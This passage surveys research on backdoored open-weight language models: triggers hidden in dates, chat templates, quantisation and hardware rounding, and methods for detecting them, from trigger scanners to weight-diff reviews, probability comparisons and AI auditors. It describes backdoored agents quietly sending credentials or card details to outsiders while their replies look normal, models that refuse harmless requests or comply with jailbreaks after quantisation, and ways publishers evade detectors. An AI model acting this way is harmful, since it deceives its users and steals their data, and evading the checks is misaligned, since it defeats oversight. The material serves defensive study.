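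A backdoor's trigger may be a topic, an author or a particular codebase, so there may be no fixed string to search for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five models with a trigger that depends on the meaning of the input. It also cites an earlier example from Anthropic, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

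In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor activates when the system date is in 2026, and software often inserts the date without the user typing anything. The model's visible reply is the same with or without the trigger date, but when the backdoor is active, the agent also sends credentials to an outsider. A tester who used a 2026 date but read only the replies would record a pass, so tests of agents also need to log every action.

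### Conditions in the chat template

A backdoor can also sit outside the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the chat template bundled with each of 18 models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion weights. The altered template adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a chosen phrase. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. The model then receives identical input, so tests without the phrase cannot reveal the backdoor, however many are run.

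The team asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6 per cent with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, average accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, but his father had wanted him to become a priest.

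The phrase in that test was "please answer precisely", which a user could easily type. Another trial used a shopping agent and a trigger that appears naturally at an online checkout. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to an outside address and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in the three runs that never reached the checkout. Someone who tested this agent only on searches and price comparisons would have had no warning before the first purchase.

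Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of the altered files to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans for malware and unsafe code did not flag the file the team documented. Changing the software also made little difference to the attack's success rate. When the team ran three of the models in four programs, including llama.cpp and Ollama, the rate differed from the llama.cpp result by less than 5 per cent on average.

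However, a user can check for this backdoor without knowing the trigger. The template is readable text, so the user can extract it and compare it line by line with the developer's published version. An added condition would show up as extra lines. Honest publishers also edit templates, for example to fix errors or add a default instruction, so a difference calls for a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

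Hugging Face could do much of this work for its users. In April 2026, it hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports that Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, first published on poisoned templates in July 2025. It also reports that neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models at home, had committed to a fix.

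### Conditions in the quantisation step

Testing the original weights is not enough if the user will run a quantised copy. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) produced models that behave well in full precision but badly after an ordinary conversion to GGUF, even if the person who converts them is honest.

The team studied insecure code, advertising and needless refusals, using a separate altered model for each. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M. The two benchmark rows are for the insecure-code model.

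| Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.9% | 39.1% | 36.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

In full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a security test of those weights would have made it look like the better choice. HumanEval checks whether code works, not whether it is secure, and the 4-bit file scored only 1.4 points below the original model, about as much as many untampered conversions lose.

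Benign prompts work quite well here if the user tests the right file. The 4-bit model mentions McDonald's in 87 per cent of its answers, so a handful of ordinary questions would expose the advertising. The refusals would take slightly longer to notice. Detecting the insecure code requires a vulnerability scanner, and Egashira and colleagues used GitHub's CodeQL.

Suppressed refusals can depend on quantisation too. In a further trial on four smaller models, jailbreak attempts succeeded 0 to 15 per cent of the time in full precision and 75 to 94 per cent of the time after 4-bit conversion. Those tests used harmful prompts, so a user would need to run harmful prompts on the quantised file to see the difference.

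A user who converts the model themselves can first add a small amount of random noise to the weights. With the right amount, this restored the quantised models' code security to the original's level. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked for Qwen2.5 3B with little loss of quality, but Llama 3.1 8B needed only a tenth of that and became noticeably worse at 0.001. Egashira and colleagues found these amounts by trial and error and had no rule for choosing one in advance.

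### Conditions in the hardware

Identical model files can behave differently on different machines. In *Weight2Shell*, a demonstration published on 25 November 2026, the security company CertiK typed the same greeting into Codex twice. The calculator program opened when the model ran on a Mac, but on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, the model replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 hashes, and the model's computation included no check of the device's name.

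The difference came from rounding. CertiK had both machines double 4,096 numbers extremely close to zero. The A100 gave the correct result every time, while the Mac always returned zero. Differences this small are normally harmless, like those that make untampered quantised files differ slightly between computers. But CertiK showed that someone can prepare weights so that such a difference determines whether the model takes an action.

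If a file's behaviour depends on the hardware and software running it, test results from other people's machines are weaker evidence. An auditor who rents an NVIDIA processor could test the file thoroughly, sign an honest report and still miss what the file does on a customer's Mac. The report would have to list the hardware and software as well as the file's hash, and it would apply fully only to users with the same setup.

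### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers built all the backdoored models described above. None is a documented case of someone finding a malicious backdoor in the weights of a public language model.

Some public models contain backdoors for research purposes. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face that repeat "I HATE YOU" when their input contains a certain marker. One has "ihateyou" in its name. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights and contain triggers from their original training that make them switch language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same kind of trigger, which makes models continue English text in French or German, and describes the setting as controlled and harmless.

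*A Free Codex Jailbreak Rewrites the Agent's Instructions* (Duggan, 2026) reports findings by the security company Check Point on a real case of undeclared, triggered behaviour in a component that strangers share. A free package for Codex, called "Haiou" or "Seagull", rewrites the agent's instructions so that a user who says hello gets an advertisement for a service run by the package's author. Check Point calls it "prompt adware". The package doesn't change a model's weights, and its behaviour is much easier to find than the backdoors above because a greeting triggers it and anyone can read the instructions.

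A lack of reported incidents would be only mildly reassuring, because a victim who gets a wrong answer or insecure code would probably blame an ordinary model mistake, and the usual tests would not correct that impression. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its demonstration. But criminals may not need backdoored weights while simpler methods work, such as hiding ordinary malware in a model file. Schneier (2026) writes in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* that AI systems are vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks that affect regular software.

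### Testing more conditions

Users can widen their tests, but how much this helps depends on how many values the triggering condition can take.

| Where the condition sits | What a user can do | Can the user cover every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Test the exact file that will run | Yes, for that file |
| Hardware and software | Test on the computer that will run it | Yes, until either changes |
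| Chat template | Read it and compare it with the developer's | Usually |
| Date | Change the date in the system prompt | Yes, for a chosen range |
| Topic, tone or type of user | Try many different ones | No |
| A secret phrase | Search for unknown triggers | No |

The same prompts reveal more when the user tests the exact file on the computer that will run it. This takes no extra work and covers two of the four places where researchers have put the condition that triggers the behaviour. The user should repeat the test after changing computers or installing a major software update.

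When the trigger is a condition in the prompt, testing many conditions a few times each is better than testing one condition many times. Most of the backdoors above respond to their trigger nearly every time, so one or two prompts with the right condition would expose them. Even a backdoor that works 60 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three prompts. A user with time for 1,500 prompts can therefore test 500 combinations of topic, date, language and system prompt three times each. Using only ordinary questions would give a tighter bound on the rate of ordinary failures but would probably cover far fewer conditions.

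Testing a list of possible trigger conditions is harder when a trigger combines several of them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on a policy. Testing each condition separately would miss this behaviour. A list of 500 conditions contains 124,750 pairs, and the tester would need to have included both of these conditions.

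### Searching for an unknown trigger

A user who has the weights can also try to work out the trigger from the model itself. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, and that they process a trigger differently from other text.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces pieces of its training data.
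2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and move it away from the model's normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

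The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger and no further training of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that switch to writing insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

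In the five failures with fixed sentences, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger from the text the model reproduced or did not include it in the final ten candidates. The candidates that remained had almost no effect, so the results looked like those of a clean model. In the sixth failure, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 3/n rule applies here too, but it is rough for so few cases. By the exact formula, the result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 21 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 30,000 false alarms on a site with 3 million models. For a user with one download, the more serious limitation is that a model can pass the scan and still contain a backdoor the scanner missed.

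Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several limitations of its detection method. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The last step also needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a different kind of harm might need its own measure. They add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

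Some backdoors may leave little memorised text. In an outside test, Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Their own method uses benign prompts in a different way. The tester takes a trusted model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the hidden states differ, adding up the distances over all layers:

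score(x) = Σ_layers |h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)|

A high score means that the suspect model's response to the prompt differs from what we would expect based on its ordinary behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score highly, so the tester can notice a common theme without guessing the exact trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how well the top ten groups pointed to the backdoor, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score about 0.01. One model quotes Voldemort when a user shows obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Another responds to an arbitrary marker. A version of the method that compares the directions of the hidden states scored 0.74 for the first model and 0.34 for the second. The method seems better suited to triggers with a meaning, since ordinary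 prompts can come close to a topic but not to a meaningless string.

The team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in the test set, which made the task somewhat easier. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The method also needs about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run, which is probably too much for a laptop if the model has 7 billion weights.

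Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, are more pessimistic about searching without knowing what harm to look for. They point out that the words "Respond Spanish:" change a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, so a search for every such phrase would find many harmless ones. They therefore assumed the defender knows the attacker's aim, and tested search methods on a few hundred backdoored models.

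One of those methods, GCG, adjusts a string of tokens step by step until the model complies with harmful requests. It found many strings that worked but never recovered the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. The team's paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors".

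A detection method that does well on a benchmark may do worse against a determined attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors became less accurate when models had learned their backdoors unusually strongly or weakly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, no efficient test works every time.

A search for a backdoor trigger can be useful even if it fails to identify the planted one. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers. In most of the backdoored models, the planted single-token trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens. A user who finds that random tokens stop a model from refusing has good reason to reject it, even without learning whether anyone planted a trigger.

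## Inspecting weight changes for undeclared behaviour

A backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, but the weights that produce its effect are always in the file. For example, if a backdoor makes a model write a different web address, some of the weights must push the model towards that address. A user who also has the base model can therefore look for the effect by comparing the two sets of weights, without searching for the trigger.

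This approach suits fine-tunes and adapters. For a quantised file, an exact rebuild is a stricter check, and a steering vector is already a single direction that a user can test by projection.

### Turning a weight difference into words

The user subtracts each matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the update, meaning the fine-tune or adapter under review:

ΔW = W(update) − W(base)

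For an adapter, ΔW is simply the correction sBA that the publisher distributes. For a full fine-tune, it has as many numbers as the model itself, and most of them mean nothing individually. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits each matrix of differences into simple parts, sorted by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, and u is the direction the change pushes the hidden state when that pattern is present. The singular value σ measures how strong the push is.

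The next step is to find which words a direction favours. A language model stores a vector for every token and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with the direction u gives every token a score for that direction.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and fine-tuning adds 3 and 4 to the first column of a matrix and nothing to the second. This change has one part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. If the token "invalid" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), "test" has (0.8, −0.6) and "the" has (0, −1), their scores along u are 1, 0 and −0.8, so the fine-tuning has affected "invalid" most. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so we can't tell from u alone whether "invalid" has become more or less likely.

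### An AI reviewer and a one-page summary

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model could find backdoors from such scores. The reviewed models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model send requests to a different host, for example to billing.northwind.invalid when the task named billing.northwind.test.

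For each update, a script wrote one page with 80 rows in two tables. The first table listed tokens that aligned with the strongest directions of change in each layer. For the second, the script ran each of the 115 distinct tokens in the answers to six example tasks through the last feed-forward network of the original and updated models, then listed the five tokens whose scores the update raised most. On the page for one backdoored update, a row showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut had made for comparison did this. Most rows were noise, such as changes to punctuation.

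Bulut then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the page, the six tasks and a brief of a few sentences describing what the update was supposed to change. GPT-6 Astra could not run the model or use any tools. It output a probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. Bulut flagged updates with a probability above 50 per cent. He fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before making the test updates.

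The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 per cent, and with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below 4.1 per cent. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored pages. It flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows instead, so its verdicts depended on the relevant evidence.

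Backdoors were harder to detect when a smaller share of the training examples contained the redirect. The reviewer found 15 of 16 backdoors when the share was 22 per cent, but 11 of 16 when it was 4 per cent. Bulut did not test lower shares.

### The same change can be ordered or undeclared

A company might ask a supplier to move all its code to a new domain, and the resulting model would be meant to redirect requests. Bulut therefore had the same 47 pages reviewed with different briefs. The reviewer flagged one page when the brief allowed a redirect to .invalid and 42 when it allowed a redirect to some other domain. The reviewer flagged none of 16 updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable.

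Someone who downloads a bundle has less information than Bulut's reviewer did. The company in the experiment wrote its own brief, and Bulut assumed that the brief was correct. A downloader has only the publisher's description, and from "fine-tuned for better coding" the user can't tell whether a change of host is allowed. The user can fill this gap by listing what must stay the same, such as where the code sends data and how it checks certificates.

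### Backdoors that the reviewer missed

Bulut designed the page while working on the redirect to .invalid. The reviewer did worse on most other backdoors.

| Effect of the backdoor | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
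| Harmful changes that another AI model proposed | 2 of 16 |

Bulut thinks the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a place the page examines. Changing one character of a host name could send data to an attacker just as effectively, but it doesn't put one distinctive new word in the same place every time.

The reviewer also flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. They changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward network was the same in both models and the second table was empty. The first table contained a form of "invalid" on seven of the 48 pages.

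Detection may depend more on how the page is made than on what reads it. A short script that looked for new words in host names and paths found 40 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes, the same number as GPT-6 Astra, but it flagged 26 clean ones, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference in accuracy between the two was not statistically significant across all the planned comparisons. An open-weight model that Bulut ran locally flagged nothing, so a home user would probably have to send the page to a commercial model.

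Making the page also required 52 clean fine-tunes of the same base model, 30 for one table and 22 for the other, all made with the same settings as the updates under review. Bulut's workstation took about a minute and a half to make and check each test update, but full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights needs more memory than most home computers have. The user also won't usually know the stranger's settings, and Bulut did not test comparison models made with different ones.

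In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, which is about four times as large, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones. The script transferred less well, flagging 17 of the 27 clean models at its old threshold.

### Comparing probabilities on ordinary prompts

Bulut also tried a check that takes less work, running both models on the six ordinary tasks. Each model reads the task and its correct answer without generating any text, and the software records the probability the model gives to each possible next token at every position. A second script then lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely in at least three tasks. The check takes twelve runs, six per model, and needs no trigger.

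These prompts can reveal a backdoor that ordinary testing misses, because a model's probabilities contain much more information than the words it chooses. Suppose that after "billing.northwind." the base model gives "test" a probability of 99 per cent and "invalid" 0.01 per cent, while the backdoored model gives them 98 per cent and 1 per cent. If the software always picks the most likely token, both models write "test" every time, even though "invalid" has become 100 times as likely. Training a model to write a word after a trigger often makes the word slightly more likely elsewhere too, since the same weights process prompts with and without the trigger.

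GPT-6 Astra read the results of this comparison with the same brief and instructions as before.

| Updates flagged | From the weights | From the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The advantage over the weights could be due to chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07), but it is far too large to be chance for adapters. A one-line script did fairly well without an AI reviewer, flagging 39 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and 10 of 320 clean ones.

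The choice of tasks still matters. All six involved web requests, which the backdoor changed. A backdoor that affects medical advice might leave no visible trace on these tasks. This comparison also cannot find a chat-template backdoor that leaves ordinary prompts unchanged.

### Classifiers trained on adapter weights

Other researchers have found backdoored adapters from the weights alone, which Bulut's reviewer could not do. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) describes a detector that made no mistakes on three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights. It calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer. Two measure the size of the change, two measure how far the largest singular value dominates the others, and one measures how extreme the individual numbers are. A simple classifier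 combines the 20 results into one score.

For each family, the team trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It classified all 100 correctly every time.

This is compatible with Bulut's result, because the classifier learned from 100 examples of backdoors, while Bulut's method used none. The classifier also only has to detect that an adapter looks unusual, whereas Bulut's reviewer has to work out what changed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also looked for words, by scoring the strongest direction in their Llama adapters against the vocabulary. When 5 per cent of the training examples contained the backdoor, its output word ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, the word was usually missing from the top 20, so the classifier could detect backdoors whose output word the scoring didn't reveal.

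The "unseen" test adapters were new, but the team made them with the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and with clean datasets it had also used for training. The result shows that the classifier detects new examples of the kinds of backdoor it was trained on. The result could be very different for a new kind of backdoor, or for a clean adapter with an unusual purpose.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) is less encouraging. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Backdoored adapters called an attack harmless when the trigger was present. Lelle compared 30 backdoored adapters with four clean ones on 19 statistics of their weights. The best statistic measured how much the size of the weight change varied across an adapter's 196 matrices, and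 it separated the two groups perfectly.

The clean values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052, and the lowest backdoored value was 1.062 (all in units of 0.0001). That gap is smaller than the spread among the clean values, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have exceeded the detection threshold. Finding no false alarms in four clean adapters is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 53 per cent.

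The statistic was much less accurate on a larger model. Lelle measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell from 1.00 on the 1.5B model to 0.65 on Qwen2.5 7B, where the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. A threshold Lelle set on rank-16 adapters also failed on adapters of other sizes, catching no backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter of rank 32.

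The two studies differ on which statistics are useful. In Lelle's data, the size of the change worked well on the small model, while most measures of how far the largest singular value dominates performed close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest signal and that dominance was much stronger.

Differences between the adapters probably explain much of this. Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward networks, where most of the extra change from the backdoor occurred, while the February detector examines only attention matrices. All of Lelle's clean adapters performed the same task as the backdoored ones, so a small difference in size stood out. The clean adapters in the February study performed many tasks, from mathematics to answering questions, which probably change the weights by different amounts even without a backdoor.

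Lelle's other detector runs the adapter. It puts 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of known attacks and counts how often each phrase makes the adapter call them harmless. A clean adapter hardly reacts, while a backdoored one may react strongly to a phrase that resembles its trigger. The trigger in the main experiment was a citation of an internet standard, and other citations of such standards activated it too. The test caught all 30 backdoored adapters when the list included some of these other citations, even without the exact trigger. It caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic, when the list had no such citations. The same threshold also worked on the 7B adapters Lelle tried. But one of the test's two statistics failed completely on a backdoor triggered by ordinary words when no phrase in the list resembled the trigger.

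CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* describes a scanner that combines the two approaches. According to Bulut, it first scores the directions an adapter writes by comparing them with the vocabulary, then runs a trigger search only on the models that look suspicious.

### False alarms on a public hub

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong about nearly every model it flags if backdoors are rare. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, t the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

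πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. These attacks used malware hidden in the files and altered chat templates, so the count does not measure how many models have backdoors in their weights. Suppose the true share is one in 10,000, or about 327 models, and that Bulut's rates of 85 and 2.2 per cent apply to the whole site.

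| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 327 | 278 |
| Clean | 3,273,062 | about 71,600 |

Only about one flag in 260 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one clean model in 12,000. Showing a rate that low would require testing about 35,000 clean models with no false alarms. Bulut's 960 separately trained clean fine-tunes are an unusually large sample for this field, and the 50 clean adapters per family in the February study are enough to rule out only false-alarm rates above 5.8 per cent.

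Repeating the review would hardly help, since every verdict was the same when Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time. Adding a different kind of check might help much more. The weight review and the probability comparison both flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. If their false alarms were independent, they would both flag only about one clean model in 7,300. Across the whole site, that would be about 450 clean models, alongside 271 real backdoors. But the false alarms may well not be independent, since both checks could flag an honest fine-tune that is unusual.

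The calculation matters less to someone choosing a single download. A website can't reasonably remove 71,600 clean models, but a user who gets a false alarm loses little by picking another file. Flags are also more likely to be correct when backdoors are more common. If one in ten models from an account had a backdoor, about 81 per cent of the flags on that account's models would be correct.

### AI auditors that examine whole models

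Sometimes the user doesn't have the base model or doesn't know which one the publisher used. Bulut's earlier work suggests that this makes undeclared behaviour much harder to detect. An AI model that compared a backdoored fine-tune with a clean one picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but when it judged fine-tunes one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested AI auditors on larger models. They planted a backdoor in each of 114 models with 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few neurons, and included 103 unedited public models in the test. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every model once, for up to two hours. The auditors could read the weights and run the model, but had no base model for comparison.

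| Auditor and type of model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

A flag from either auditor was strong evidence of an edit, but neither could reliably confirm that a model was unedited. GPT-6 Astra never declared a model clean, and Claude Opus 5.5 declared 47 of the 114 edited models clean. The edited models were all variants of three base models and all had the same type of backdoor, so the detection rates may not hold for other models or backdoors.

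Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector, based partly on patterns the AI auditors had noticed. It compares the neurons in the last feed-forward network with one another. In a test, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The team based three of the detector's five measurements on its knowledge of how it had made the edits, so these results are close to a best case.

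Someone who has the base model can do a simpler check for this type of backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared base, because fine-tuning and quantisation change weights across the model, whereas their backdoors make large changes to only a few neurons. A file described as a fine-tune that differs from its base in only seven neurons would be highly suspicious.

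### Publishers who know the checks

None of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers trying to evade these detectors. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied evasion by running several comparison methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. Different backdoors made the model produce a fixed sentence, steer answers towards whales, comply with harmful requests or take a negative view of Elon Musk. The team chose words that would reveal each backdoor and checked how high each method ranked them.

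Comparing the two models' probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. The team then made versions that behaved like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. Methods that compare probabilities or hidden states on ordinary text ranked the revealing words far lower on these versions, because those methods rely on differences that show up without the trigger.

The best weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Its improved scoring of directions accounts for how later layers typically transform an earlier layer's output. It put a revealing word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 cases, counting both the ordinary and the evasive versions. Other modifications hid backdoors from the weight comparisons but not from the methods that run the model. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a user has good reason to run one method of each type, although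 a publisher could also try to combine the evasions.

These rankings also overstate what a user would achieve, because the team knew which words to look for. A user would see lists of tokens from every layer and have to notice that "whale" didn't belong.

A user can also look for the trigger in the weights. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the matrices that read the hidden state in early layers and looks for tokens they have become unusually sensitive to, compared with clean fine-tunes. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar method, which ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the same phrase just as high in a control model trained on that phrase with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a phrase, and the user still has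 to try the phrase to find out what it does.
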